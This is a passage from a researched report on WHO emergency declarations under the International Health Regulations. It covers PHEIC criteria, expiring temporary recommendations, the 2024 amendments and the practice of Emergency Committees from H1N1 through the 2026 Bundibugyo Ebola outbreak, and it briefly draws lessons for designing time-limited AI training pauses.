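# WHO emergency committees and expiring temporary recommendations, and what they suggest for time-limited AI training pauses

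## The International Health Regulations and their emergency powers

The International Health Regulations (IHR) govern how states and the World Health Organization (WHO) detect, report and respond to disease that may cross borders. They allow the head of WHO to declare an international health emergency before anyone knows how bad an outbreak will be. The head of WHO then issues advice to governments, which lapses after three months unless renewed.

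WHO is the United Nations health agency, based in Geneva. Its member states meet once a year in the World Health Assembly, which governs the organisation and adopts its rules. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus since 2017, runs WHO between those meetings. The IHR bind 197 states, known as States Parties, which include nearly every country in the world. Older accounts give 196 because Palestine joined only in December 2025.

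The Assembly adopted the IHR under its power in the WHO Constitution to make regulations against the spread of disease, so governments did not have to sign and ratify them as they would an ordinary treaty. According to *International Health Regulations Amendments* (2024), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, the research office of the US Congress, such regulations take effect automatically for every state after a notice period, unless its government tells the Director-General that it rejects them or wants to modify its obligations. This opt-out rule largely explains why the IHR have 197 parties. The briefing also notes that WHO has no authority to enforce the IHR, and that as of 2024 no state had ever used their formal dispute procedure against another.

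### From a list of diseases to a general test

International rules of this kind go back to the mid-nineteenth century. Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, trace them to the International Sanitary Conventions, which European states developed largely to keep out cholera, and later plague and yellow fever. WHO replaced the conventions in 1951 with regulations that covered six diseases. The Assembly dropped typhus and relapsing fever in 1969, when it also gave the regulations their present name, and dropped smallpox in 1981 after the disease had disappeared. States then had a duty under the Regulations to notify WHO only of plague, cholera and yellow fever, and not of a new disease, even if it was worse.

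Member states had recognized the problem by 1995, when they called for a revision that would reflect the growth of air traffic and the appearance of new threats, but ten years went by without a new text. The delay ended because of SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), which spread from southern China to other countries in 2002 and 2003. SARS could not have been on the regulations' list of diseases, since nobody had seen it before. Adding it afterwards would not have prepared the regulations for the next unknown disease.

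The 2005 revision therefore replaced the closed list with a general test. The IHR now apply to health hazards of any kind, including chemical and radioactive ones, and a state must report an event because of its possible effects on other countries. WHO may also consider reports from sources other than the government concerned, which matters when that government is reluctant to report. The Assembly adopted the new text in May 2005, and it entered into force on 15 June 2007. Phelan and Gostin still find a "containment bias" in it because the drafters wrote much about stopping disease at borders but little about preventing outbreaks at their source or about who gets vaccines.

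The revision also created the emergency system's central term, "public health emergency of international concern" (PHEIC). It means an extraordinary event that poses a health risk to other states through international spread and may need a coordinated international response.

### From a first report to advice that expires

WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out the current procedure in full. The main steps are as follows.

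1. A state that finds an event on its territory which may amount to a PHEIC must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing it.
2. WHO assesses the notification together with any reports from other sources, and can ask the state to verify those reports, again with 24 hours for a first reply.
3. If the Director-General comes to think that a PHEIC is under way, he or she consults the state where it is happening, and the two have 48 hours to agree.
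4. An Emergency Committee, a group of experts whom the Director-General convenes for that one event, gives its advice.
5. The Director-General alone makes the determination, the formal finding that the event is a PHEIC.
6. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which are non-binding advice to the affected state and to others on measures such as the handling of travellers and goods.
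7. The recommendations expire automatically three months after their issue, unless the Director-General extends them for up to three months more.

Unlike the temporary recommendations, the determination of an emergency has no expiry date. It stands until the Director-General decides that the emergency is over, and the recommendations can lapse or change in the meantime.

According to the Congressional Research Service, a determination alerts governments to activate their own emergency plans, and it can make money available from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund and from the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank administers. It does not itself close borders or quarantine anyone. The US health secretary, for instance, responded to the COVID-19 determination by declaring a public health emergency, whose legal force came from American law rather than the IHR.

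The procedure was most recently used for an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus in Ituri, a province in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). The virus causes a form of Ebola disease that had no approved vaccine or specific treatment at the time. By 16 May 2026, health authorities had counted eight laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Ituri, according to TimesLIVE's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DRC, Uganda health emergency of international concern* (2026). Two more confirmed cases had appeared in Kampala, the capital of Uganda, within 24 hours of each other. The Director-General consulted the two governments and determined that the event was a PHEIC.

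He did so before the Emergency Committee had met. Steps 4 and 5 can switch order when the Director-General and the affected states agree that there is an emergency, in which case the Regulations direct him to ask the committee what to recommend. The later steps were then repeated about every three months. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) contains the temporary recommendations of 24 August, which were addressed to groups of states according to the risk each faced. The committee met for a third time on 17 November, and ten days later WHO (2026) announced updated recommendations.

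### The nine emergencies so far

Directors-General have determined nine PHEICs since the 2005 rules took effect.

| Emergency | Determined | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza ("swine flu") | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 | 15½ months |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Still open | More than 12 years |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 | Almost 20 months |
| Zika | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 | 9½ months |
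| Ebola, eastern DRC | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 | 11 months |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 | 3 years 3 months |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | 9½ months |
| Mpox, new variant | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | Almost 13 months |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo), DRC and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | Still open | More than 6 months |

Accounts differ by a day on two of the starting dates, but the difference doesn't affect this report's conclusions. Some give 26 April 2009 for the H1N1 determination and 16 May 2026 for the Bundibugyo one.

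Two of the nine emergencies remain open. Polio is unusual because it is a long eradication campaign that has run under an emergency declaration for more than twelve years. The Bundibugyo epidemic is an emergency in the ordinary sense. According to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the Director-General followed the committee's advice on 18 November 2026 and determined that it was still a PHEIC. By 17 November, the DRC had recorded 11,613 confirmed cases, including 5,678 deaths. Kenya and Nigeria had also had cases, but no new ones in the latest reporting period. The Director-General had acted six months earlier, when there were ten confirmed cases in two countries.

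All seven closed emergencies lasted at least nine months, as the last column shows, and the median was almost thirteen. They could outlast the three-month term partly because it applies only to the temporary recommendations, not to the determination that an emergency exists. In each emergency, the Director-General had to extend the recommendations or issue new ones for states to have current advice after the first three months.

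Ending an emergency has not always been final either. The WHO ended the mpox emergency in May 2023, then declared another fifteen months later because of a new variant.

The table also leaves out every event that never received a determination. The best known is MERS, a respiratory disease related to SARS, which reached more than 24 countries from 2012 onwards and had killed 876 people by May 2020. Deciding how strong the evidence must be before the Director-General acts is harder than it looks from the definition of a PHEIC.

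### The 2024 amendments and the states that refused them

COVID-19 left many governments dissatisfied with the IHR. The United States and several other countries proposed amendments in January 2022, and later proposals brought the total to more than 300. The Assembly adopted a much smaller set by consensus on 1 June 2024, and these amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025.

The main change to the emergency powers is a second, higher level of alarm. A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC that comes from a communicable disease and meets four further conditions. It must be spreading widely in several states, exceeding what their health systems can cope with, and causing substantial social or economic disruption, though for each of these three a high risk is enough. It must also require rapid international action that involves whole governments and societies. States turned down a proposal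 for an "early action alert" below the PHEIC, so an event that worries WHO but doesn't meet the definition of a PHEIC still has no formal status. The Bundibugyo epidemic was the first event that a Director-General had to assess against both definitions under the new text. TimesLIVE reported that he found it to be a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency.

Other amendments deal with fairer access to vaccines and medicines, finance for poorer countries, and a new committee of States Parties, which is meant to help governments carry out the rules but has no power to punish them.

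Eleven States Parties rejected the package: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven said their parliaments had to approve new international obligations first, and they can withdraw their rejections once that has happened. The rejections by Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States look political, and rest mostly on the belief that the IHR intrude on national sovereignty. The US health secretary and secretary of state announced their country's rejection on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, in *Joint Statement by Secretary of Health and Human Services Robert F. Kennedy* (Kennedy and Rubio, 2025). An earlier US administration had helped to start the process three and a half years before.

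A state that rejects amendments to the IHR remains bound by the earlier text. In *Update from the World Health Organization*, a set of slides from after December 2025, WHO officials Shideed and Barragán Montes count 184 States Parties under the 2024 text. Nine more remain under the 2005 rules with only the minor changes of 2014 and 2022: the United States, Canada, Brazil, Italy, Argentina, Austria, the Czech Republic, Israel and the Philippines. Germany no longer appears among the states that rejected the amendments, which implies that it has withdrawn its rejection.

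The last four, Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia, had refused even the 2022 changes, which did little more than shorten the timetable for future amendments. WHO gave them a later date, 19 September 2026, for the 2024 text to take effect. They could reject it until March of that year, and the Netherlands already had. These numbers will change as parliaments vote.

President Trump has ordered the United States to leave WHO, but Phelan and Gostin distinguish WHO membership from being a State Party to the IHR, and the WHO slides still list the United States as a party.

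States are bound by different versions of the Regulations, but this matters less for the powers most relevant here. The PHEIC, the Emergency Committee, the temporary recommendation and its three-month expiry all date from 2005 and apply to all 197 states under either version. The refusing states have not accepted the pandemic emergency. No Director-General has yet declared one, so it is uncertain what a declaration would mean for the United States or Brazil.

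### Training pauses

A training pause halts the computation that produces or improves an advanced AI model, either for a stated period or until a stated condition is met. Deciding when to start one involves a difficulty health officials also face, since proof that a model is dangerous may come only with the damage, but a halt on weaker evidence will sometimes turn out to have been needless and expensive. One possible solution is a power to act early for a fixed term. The halt then ends without anyone having to win an argument for ending it, and those who want more time must make their case again with better evidence. WHO has used a roughly similar power since 2009, though it can only advise governments, whereas a training pause would have to stop someone from doing something they want to do.

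## How much evidence an emergency declaration needs

The IHR do not specify how sure the Director-General must be before declaring an emergency. They contain a definition, a questionnaire for governments and a list of factors to consider, but no probability threshold, minimum number of cases or standard of proof such as the "balance of probabilities" used in civil courts. The amount of evidence required has therefore depended on how Emergency Committees and Directors-General interpret a few broad terms, and their interpretations have varied between outbreaks.

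### The definition and the tests around it

A PHEIC must first be an "extraordinary event". The amended text that WHO circulated in 2024 does not define "extraordinary", but it defines most of the other terms in ways that make the test easier to meet. An "event" is either a manifestation of disease or "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease", so an emergency could in principle begin before anyone has fallen ill. The event must also be a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease, and a "public health risk" is a likelihood of something that may harm people's health. Finally, the event need only "potentially" require a coordinated international response.

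Because of the word "potentially", the Director-General only has to think that countries might need to act together. He or she can declare an emergency before laboratories have found the cause, and while the outbreak might still die out by itself. The disease doesn't need to have crossed a border either. Mullen, Potter and colleagues point out in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (2020) that waiting for it to do so would defeat the purpose of rules meant to reduce international spread.

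Governments face a separate and easier test when deciding whether to report an outbreak. Annex 2 to the Regulations contains four questions: is the event's public health impact serious, is the event unusual or unexpected, is there a significant risk of international spread, and is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify WHO. *Global Public Health Security* notes that each answer requires some judgement. The examples in the annex make it fairly easy to answer yes. For instance, an event can count as serious with few or no human cases, and enquiries from foreign officials or the international press count towards the risk of restrictions. Under the 2024 text, a government that knows too little to answer should still keep WHO informed, whereas the older wording only allowed it to.

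States must also report any single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new subtype of human influenza, whatever the circumstances. Notification only starts WHO's own assessment, so such a case is not automatically a PHEIC. *From PHEIC to PHECs*, an article on African health governance, confuses the two tests. It gives two of the three elements of the PHEIC definition as the trigger for notification, but the actual trigger is a "yes" to two of the four questions in Annex 2.

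The Director-General's own decision falls under Article 12, which lists five things to consider:

- information from the affected states;
- the questions in Annex 2;
- the Emergency Committee's advice;
- scientific principles, together with the available scientific evidence and other relevant information;
- an assessment of the risks to human health, of international spread and of interference with international traffic.

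The article does not rank or weight these factors. The word "available" means the Director-General can base a decision on whatever studies exist, however few. The Regulations define scientific evidence as information "furnishing a level of proof" by accepted methods, but do not specify the level.

Interference with traffic can count in either direction. Under Annex 2, a risk of travel bans is a reason to report an outbreak, but a committee may treat the same risk as a reason not to declare an emergency if it thinks a declaration would provoke the bans.

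There are reasonable arguments for leaving out a numerical threshold. The probability that justifies an alarm depends on how bad the outcome could be, so a one-in-twenty chance of a very lethal pandemic may justify one when an even chance of a mild outbreak does not. Nobody can estimate the probability or the severity well in the first days of an outbreak. But without a stated threshold, it is hard to show that a committee decided wrongly or to predict what the next committee will do with similar facts.

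### Declarations ahead of the proof: H1N1 and Zika

The Director-General first used the power early in an outbreak. According to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*, the first Emergency Committee met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene it. On the day of that meeting, 25 April 2009, the Director-General determined that the new H1N1 influenza was a PHEIC. The virus had appeared in three countries, and health authorities had detected the first cases about a month before.

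The committee acknowledged gaps in what it knew about H1N1's spread, according to *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, a study of committee statements from 2009 to 2023. H1N1 was still at phase 3 on WHO's separate scale of pandemic phases, since abandoned. Phase 3 was for viruses that pass mainly from animals to people. The committee's first advice was correspondingly modest. It proposed that countries look harder for unusual outbreaks of influenza-like illness, as *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* records.

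Critics later accused WHO of overreacting and feeding public fear. Later estimates gave them some support by putting the death toll at about the level of seasonal influenza, although the pandemic took more years of life because more of the dead were under 65. Still, a mild outcome is weak evidence that the April decision was wrong. The definition of a PHEIC contains no minimum death rate, and nobody could have measured the death rate of a virus that doctors had known about for a month. If WHO can act on early evidence, it will sometimes declare emergencies over diseases that turn out to be ordinary in scale. The criticism applies better to the length of the emergency, which WHO did not end until August 2010, after more than a year in which to learn how severe the virus was.

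In the Zika emergency, the uncertainty was about cause. By early 2016, twenty-five countries in the Americas had reported cases of Zika, a mosquito-borne virus. Doctors had also found clusters of microcephaly, a condition in which a baby is born with an unusually small head, and of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. These clusters, rather than the infection itself, alarmed WHO. At the committee's first meeting, on 1 February, officials described the clusters as "temporally associated" with the virus in some settings, meaning that the two had appeared there at around the same time, according to WHO (2016).

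The coincidence of two things is weak evidence that one caused the other. WHO's Zika committee met for less than four hours, and the Director-General declared an emergency the same day. The declaration covered the clusters of neurological disorders, not Zika itself. HospiMedica International's *Zika Virus Declared a Global Public Health Emergency* (2016) described the link between infection in pregnancy and microcephaly as strongly suspected but unproven, and reported that WHO had recommended research into it.

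The evidence that Zika caused both conditions grew stronger soon after the declaration. On 24 March, WHO called Zika "highly likely" to be a cause, in a situation report that Global & Disaster Medicine reposted (2016). A week later, WHO's *Zika Virus Microcephaly and Guillain-Barré Syndrome Situation Report* (2016) cited "strong scientific consensus" that Zika was a cause, based on observational, cohort and case-control studies. WHO's *Zika situation report* (2016) of 14 April repeated the finding. The first statement of consensus came 59 days after the declaration, when the first three-month term of the temporary recommendations still had about a month to run.

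Zika is the best example so far of a declaration made on suspicion that later evidence confirmed. It is only one case, and a lucky one in some respects, because the question was narrow and researchers could answer it by comparing affected babies with unaffected ones. Had the studies found no link, the declaration would still have met the definition on 1 February, because a credible suspicion was all anyone had that day. A committee that waited for proof would have lost two months in which pregnant women needed advice.

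### Delays over Ebola in Congo and COVID-19

The Ebola outbreak that began in the eastern DRC in 2018 involved much less scientific doubt. Scientists already knew what the virus was, how it spread and how often it killed. The Emergency Committee still advised against a declaration three times, in October 2018 and in April and June 2019, before it recommended one on 17 July 2019, more than eleven months into the outbreak.

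The committee's reasons for not declaring an emergency changed from meeting to meeting. At first it saw a high risk of spread within the country and the region, but thought spread beyond the bordering countries unlikely. It didn't explain why spread to a bordering country would not count as a "risk to other States". In April it saw "no added benefit" in a declaration. Cases then appeared in Uganda, and in June, when more than 1,400 people had died, the committee accepted that these cases were international spread and that the event was extraordinary. It also called on other countries to increase their funding and support. Yet it concluded that the outbreak did not meet all three criteria, and that formal temporary recommendations would not improve the response.

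The July decision followed the first confirmed case in Goma, a city of about two million people that the committee described as a gateway to the rest of the country and the world. The committee also argued that the outbreak had received too little international attention and that a declaration would attract more. Neither this argument for a declaration nor the earlier argument against one, that it would bring "no added benefit", is part of the definition.

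Pielke's *WHO Declarations of Public Health Emergencies Need to Better Use Expert Advice* quotes the legal scholar David Fidler, who accused the committee of an "astonishing lack of fidelity to the text of the IHR". Fidler's reading fits the wording better than the committee's. The committee had accepted two of the three elements by June, and it is hard to see how an outbreak for which it wanted more international help did not "potentially" require a coordinated international response.

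However, the committee was seriously worried about the unintended consequences of a declaration, and it debated at length how one might affect the response. Governments might have closed borders or cut trade with a poor region that depended on outside help. This worry is relevant if a declaration is a tool, to be used only when it will do more good than harm, but not if it is a finding of fact, like a diagnosis. Mullen and colleagues treat it as a finding of fact. They argue that committees should consider only the technical evidence on the three criteria, and that WHO should deal with harmful travel bans separately. Their position fits the definition well but is harder to square with Article 12, which requires the Director-General to assess the risk of interference with international traffic.

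Later events offer some evidence against the claim of "no added benefit". A 2020 comment, reprinted by the South African medical news service Medical Brief, attributes a major reduction in Ebola cases to the increased resources and attention around the declaration. The timing fits, but on 1 February 2016 timing was also all that linked Zika to microcephaly, and nobody has done the equivalent of a case-control study for declarations.

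Six months later, on 22 January 2020, the COVID-19 committee first met to consider a new virus, only three weeks after WHO had learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019. By then there were 309 cases and six deaths in mainland China, and five confirmed cases in four other countries. The virus was already passing from person to person. Jee, who was on the committee, reports in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (2020) that it had 15 members.

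On the first day, the members found the data from China insufficient for a decision. When they continued on 23 January, they split almost evenly and concluded that it was too early for a PHEIC. They met again on 30 January, and the Director-General declared one, citing the significant number of new cases in other countries.

The committee could have advised a declaration on 22 January under the text of the definition. A new virus was spreading between people and had reached several countries, and the shortage of data from China was arguably a reason for more concern. WHO had declared H1N1 a PHEIC on evidence that was no stronger. Some members evidently saw the missing data as a reason to wait, while others wanted a declaration. The Regulations could not settle the disagreement, because they contain no rule on who bears the burden of proof when facts are missing.

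It is harder to say whether the extra week mattered. Clift (2020), in *Coronavirus*, asks whether earlier action could have changed the course of events, both for the January declaration and for 11 March, when WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic. According to Jee, one purpose of the declaration was to prompt countries with weak health systems to prepare. Those countries had almost six weeks between the declaration and 11 March, so seven more days would have been a modest addition, useful only to governments that acted on the declaration.

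### How consistently committees applied the criteria

The four cases might not be representative, so Mullen and colleagues examined all 66 committee meetings, on nine events, from the start of the 2005 rules to early 2020. They read the official statement from each meeting and recorded which of the three criteria the committee had mentioned, explicitly or by implication, and in what words. They also noted other factors that seemed to affect the advice, such as gaps in knowledge, approaching mass gatherings and sustained community transmission. They left out the press conferences, where the explanations depended on what journalists asked.

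| Event | Meetings | PHEIC? | Treatment of the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 9 | Yes | All three met at the first meeting |
| MERS | 10 | No | Spread a concern, but event never "extraordinary" |
| Polio | 22 | Yes | All three met |
| Ebola, West Africa | 9 | Yes | All three met |
| Zika | 5 | Yes | No explicit mention of any of the three at the first meeting |
| Yellow fever | 2 | No | International risk and need for support both acknowledged |
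| Ebola, DRC, ninth outbreak | 1 | No | Response already "rapid and comprehensive" |
| Ebola, DRC, tenth outbreak | 6 | Yes, at the fourth | Need for a coordinated response accepted only at the fourth |
| COVID-19 | 2 | Yes, at the second | Event never "extraordinary" |

Comparing pairs of events shows the contradictions most clearly. Zika became an emergency although the committee's first statement did not mention any of the criteria, while yellow fever did not become one although its committee accepted that there was a risk to other states and that the response needed more international support. Ignorance about the virus helped to make H1N1 and Zika extraordinary events. MERS was also a new and poorly understood virus, and in 2015 it caused 186 confirmed cases and 38 deaths in South Korea, but its committee met ten times without calling the event extraordinary. The polio committee cited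 the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, as a reason to expect international spread, but the MERS committee did not, even though MERS was centred on the Middle East.

Committees also disagreed about what the third criterion means. For H1N1, polio and West African Ebola, an event qualified if it needed any international coordination. In the ninth Congolese Ebola outbreak, the committee wanted the whole international community to support the response but advised against a PHEIC because the response was already going well. On that reading, a dangerous outbreak doesn't qualify if the response is good.

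This kind of study has limits. Mullen and colleagues acknowledge that a committee may have reasoned more carefully in private than in print, and a third of the statements concern polio alone. Counting implied mentions also takes judgement. According to *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, the H1N1 declaration did not explicitly mention that the event was extraordinary, whereas Mullen and colleagues count that criterion as met. The two teams differ over a statement of only 217 words, so the individual entries are less certain than the general finding of inconsistency, which both teams reached.

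The later study covers 101 statements, up to November 2023, and finds some improvement. Statements averaged 1,020 words before COVID-19 and 2,992 afterwards, and the 2022 mpox committee was the first to discuss all three criteria clearly and in substance. Fuller explanations make a decision easier to criticize, but they don't change how much evidence a declaration needs. Some members of the mpox committee objected that the criteria were not adequate for an informed decision.

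Recent practice still goes beyond the text. In May 2026, there were two severe multi-country outbreaks at the same time, one of Bundibugyo virus in the DRC and Uganda and one of a hantavirus on a cruise ship. The two pathogens had similar early death rates, but only the first outbreak became a PHEIC. *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?* (Craig, Sheel and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to how the viruses spread, their epidemic potential, the effect on travel and trade, and geopolitics. How a virus spreads clearly belongs in the assessment, and Article 12 allows for the effect on travel, but the criteria don't mention geopolitics.

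Mullen and colleagues recommend written guidelines on how to interpret each criterion and more training for committee members. They also recommend adding legal experts to the committees, which had never included specialists in global health law. None of this would require amending the International Health Regulations. Whoever writes the trigger for an AI training pause will also have to choose between a vague standard that can cover unforeseen dangers and a precise one that different panels would apply in the same way. The WHO record suggests that a vague standard needs published interpretations from the start.

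### Proposals for an intermediate level

Many critics blame the all-or-nothing alarm more than the wording of the criteria. Until 2025, a Director-General could only declare a PHEIC or declare nothing. On 23 January 2020, the COVID-19 committee split over whether the outbreak was a PHEIC and complained of the "restrictive and binary nature" of the choice. The Director-General declared a PHEIC a week later, and afterwards said that the Regulations should allow for intermediate levels.

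The objection to an all-or-nothing alarm is that it comes too late, because a declaration does more than warn governments. *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (Eccleston-Turner, 2020) describes it as a call for political, financial and technical support. A declaration also gives the Director-General the power to issue temporary recommendations, and it may set off border closures that nobody at WHO wants. Committee members who would warn governments on moderate evidence may want much stronger evidence before they accept these other consequences. A lower alert level would let them issue the warning alone.

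WHO already has some ways to warn governments without a declaration. Under Article 11, it must send states, in confidence, the information they need to respond to a public health risk. It may also share that information more widely in some circumstances, such as when it has confirmed international spread. Since the 2024 amendments to a related provision, WHO should also share what it knows when an affected state turns down its help and the risk is serious enough. Previously, this was optional. But a confidential notice doesn't carry the public weight of a declaration, and temporary recommendations still require a PHEIC.

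H1N1 and Zika also complicate the objection. Both committees worked under the same yes-or-no rule as the COVID-19 committee and supported a declaration at their first meeting on incomplete evidence, so the rule permits early action. By 2019, committees seem to have become more worried about the side effects of a declaration. A lower level of alert would help only if governments reacted to it more calmly than to a full declaration, and a formal "early action alert" might also have led to travel bans.

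An intermediate level would have required a change to the Regulations, and Mullen and colleagues note that Annex 2 does not provide for a declaration in several stages. States rejected the early alert when they negotiated the 2024 amendments, and instead added the pandemic emergency as a level above the PHEIC. Outside the IHR, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency, can now declare a public health emergency of continental security. *From PHEIC to PHECs* presents this power as a way for the continent to regain control over its health security.

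Under the amended Article 12, a Director-General who decides that an event is a PHEIC must then decide whether it is also a pandemic emergency. A pandemic emergency requires more evidence than a PHEIC, because a risk to other states is not enough. Health systems, for instance, must be overwhelmed or at "high risk" of being overwhelmed. The text puts no figure on "high risk". Chemical and radioactive hazards can't qualify, because the definition covers only communicable diseases.

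The higher level brings few new powers. The articles on WHO's response and on temporary recommendations apply to a PHEIC "including a pandemic emergency", so the Director-General can issue the same kind of advice at both levels. The main gain is that WHO now has a legal term the public will understand. Few people outside public health know what a PHEIC is, and in 2020 the word "pandemic" had no formal role in the Regulations.

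*How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* warns that the amendments may increase the confusion. "Wide geographical spread" in the new definition overlaps with "international spread" in the old one, and committees have never agreed on what the old one means. The study suggests that a lower level could still be created by using "unusual or unexpected" as the test for an ordinary PHEIC and keeping "extraordinary" for a pandemic emergency. States would probably have to amend the Regulations again to do this.

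A committee today with the evidence available on 22 January 2020 would face the same yes-or-no choice about a PHEIC that divided the 2020 committee. If it advised declaring one, the Director-General would then have to answer a second question, with a higher threshold, using the same 309 cases.

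## Who decides: the committee advises, the Director-General determines

Under Article 49 of the Regulations, an Emergency Committee gives its views to the Director-General, who makes the final determination. The committee can neither declare an emergency nor block one. The Director-General also picks its members, decides when they meet and supplies the information they discuss. For years these powers made little visible difference, because Directors-General declared emergencies only when a committee had recommended it. Tedros has since declared an emergency twice without such a recommendation, over mpox in 2022 and Ebola in 2026.

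### How a committee is formed and works

Committee members come mainly from the IHR Expert Roster, a standing list of specialists in all relevant fields. The Director-General appoints the experts on the roster and must include one nominee from each State Party that requests it. For each event, the Director-General selects a committee from the roster or WHO's other expert panels, considering the expertise needed and geographical balance. Under the text WHO circulated in 2024, the committee should include at least one expert nominated by an affected state. The Director-General can also appoint technical advisers.

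Committees vary in size. Dolea's *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions*, a set of slides by the head of WHO's IHR secretariat, lists 11 members and one adviser for polio, and 18 members and 12 advisers for COVID-19. Four people appear on both lists, including John Mackenzie, who had also chaired the H1N1 committee in 2009. Repeat members bring experience of earlier emergencies, but relying on them means that a fairly small group gives much of the advice. A panel that reviewed the Regulations after COVID-19 suggested an open call for experts to join the roster and more attention to younger experts.

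WHO's report on the mpox meeting of 21 July 2022 shows how a meeting runs. Fifteen of the committee's 16 members joined the seven-hour meeting, along with ten advisers, nearly all of them by video. A WHO lawyer explained the committee's mandate, and an ethics officer reminded everyone to keep the discussions confidential and to disclose personal, professional, financial or intellectual interests. WHO checked each participant for conflicts of interest and found none. WHO staff presented the figures, and officials from Spain, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Nigeria described their own outbreaks and took questions. The committee then went into closed session to discuss whether there was an emergency and to consider temporary recommendations that WHO staff had already drafted.

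An affected state has a right to present its views to the committee, but it cannot ask for a postponement to do so. The Regulations contain no voting rule for Emergency Committees. The Review Committee, a separate panel that advises on how the Regulations are working, decides by majority vote, and dissenters can add their own report. Emergency Committee members instead state their positions in turn to see where the majority lies. Tedros has argued that a formal vote would amount to a decision, which is his to make. The post-COVID review recommended that members should not have to reach a consensus, and committee reports now set out both sides of a disagreement without naming who took which side.

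### The secret committee of 2009

WHO kept the names of the H1N1 committee's members secret throughout the emergency. Mackenzie told reviewers that his was the only name known outside the committee (Intellectual Property Watch, *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response*, 2010). Margaret Chan, then Director-General, said that secrecy protected the experts from "commercial or other influences" and that she had always intended to release the names at the end (Intellectual Property Watch, *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*, 2010).

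Critics suspected that secrecy protected the drug industry instead. The committee had also advised Chan on declaring a pandemic, a separate step she took in June 2009. *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, an editorial in the medical journal BMJ, complained that this decision, made on the advice of people whose names only WHO knew, had triggered costly vaccine contracts. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) said it "seriously regrets" that WHO would not publish the members' names and interests.

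The charge about vaccine contracts turned out to be weak. *WHO director replies to BMJ critique of pandemic actions*, published by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, cites a Nature report that the United States, Britain, France, Canada and others had ordered large amounts of vaccine well before the pandemic declaration. The BMJ's writers conceded the point.

The complaint about secrecy was stronger. WHO released the names in August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over (Intellectual Property Watch, *WHO Declares Flu Pandemic Over; Experts Behind Response To Be Revealed*, 2010). Six of the 15 members and one adviser had interests to declare, according to KEI's *WHO releases names of experts and advisor to the Emergency Committee*. One member's laboratory did contract work for several vaccine manufacturers. WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee* states that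 none of these interests was serious enough to exclude anyone, and that the members knew about them at the time.

WHO may have been right about that, but nobody outside WHO could check until the emergency was over. Secrecy can keep a company from finding out whom to lobby, but it doesn't protect against a company that already knows a member because it pays for their research.

WHO has since stopped withholding members' names, and its *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee* lists them with their posts. The 2024 amendments require the Director-General to tell all States Parties who was on a committee, as well as what it advised, and to send them the evidence behind any temporary recommendations. The older text did not require the Director-General to disclose the membership or the evidence.

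### The two routes through Article 12

Under Article 12, the committee's job depends on how the Director-General's consultation with the affected government turns out.

If the Director-General and the country where the event is occurring agree that there is an emergency, the Director-General has to ask the committee only about temporary recommendations.

If the Director-General and the government cannot agree within 48 hours, Article 12 refers the question to the procedure in Article 49. It doesn't expressly require the committee to advise on whether there is an emergency, but it has that effect, because under Article 49 the committee's views go to the Director-General before the final determination, and the existence of an emergency is the first question on the list that a Director-General may put to a committee. The government can argue against a declaration but cannot veto one. The 48-hour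 limit applies only to the talks with the government, and neither the committee nor the Director-General has a deadline after that.

Article 12 also lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General must consider in any determination. On a strict reading, the Director-General would therefore have to convene a committee before every declaration, and the shorter route would save almost no time. It seems more sensible to read the requirement as applying only when a committee has given advice, but the article doesn't settle the matter.

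Until 2026 the question had no practical importance, because Directors-General always convened the committee before making a determination. WHO staff screen events earlier, considering in each rapid risk assessment whether the event should go to a committee. Dolea argues that announcing a committee meeting already alerts governments, which would partly answer the complaint that WHO has no intermediate level of alarm.

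### Mpox in July 2022: a declaration without a consensus

Mpox, then called monkeypox, is a viral disease related to smallpox. It had occurred for decades in West and Central Africa, but in 2022 it began to spread quickly in Europe and the Americas, mostly among men who have sex with men. When the committee first met, on 23 June, countries had reported 3,040 cases. Eleven members thought the outbreak was not a PHEIC and three thought it was. Tedros agreed with the majority, according to the *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas.

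Tedros reconvened the committee four weeks later. By the time he announced his decision on 23 July, there were more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories, and five people had died. The committee had moved closer to recommending a declaration, but nine members were against it and six in favour. These figures come from WHO's transcript of his press conference (2022).

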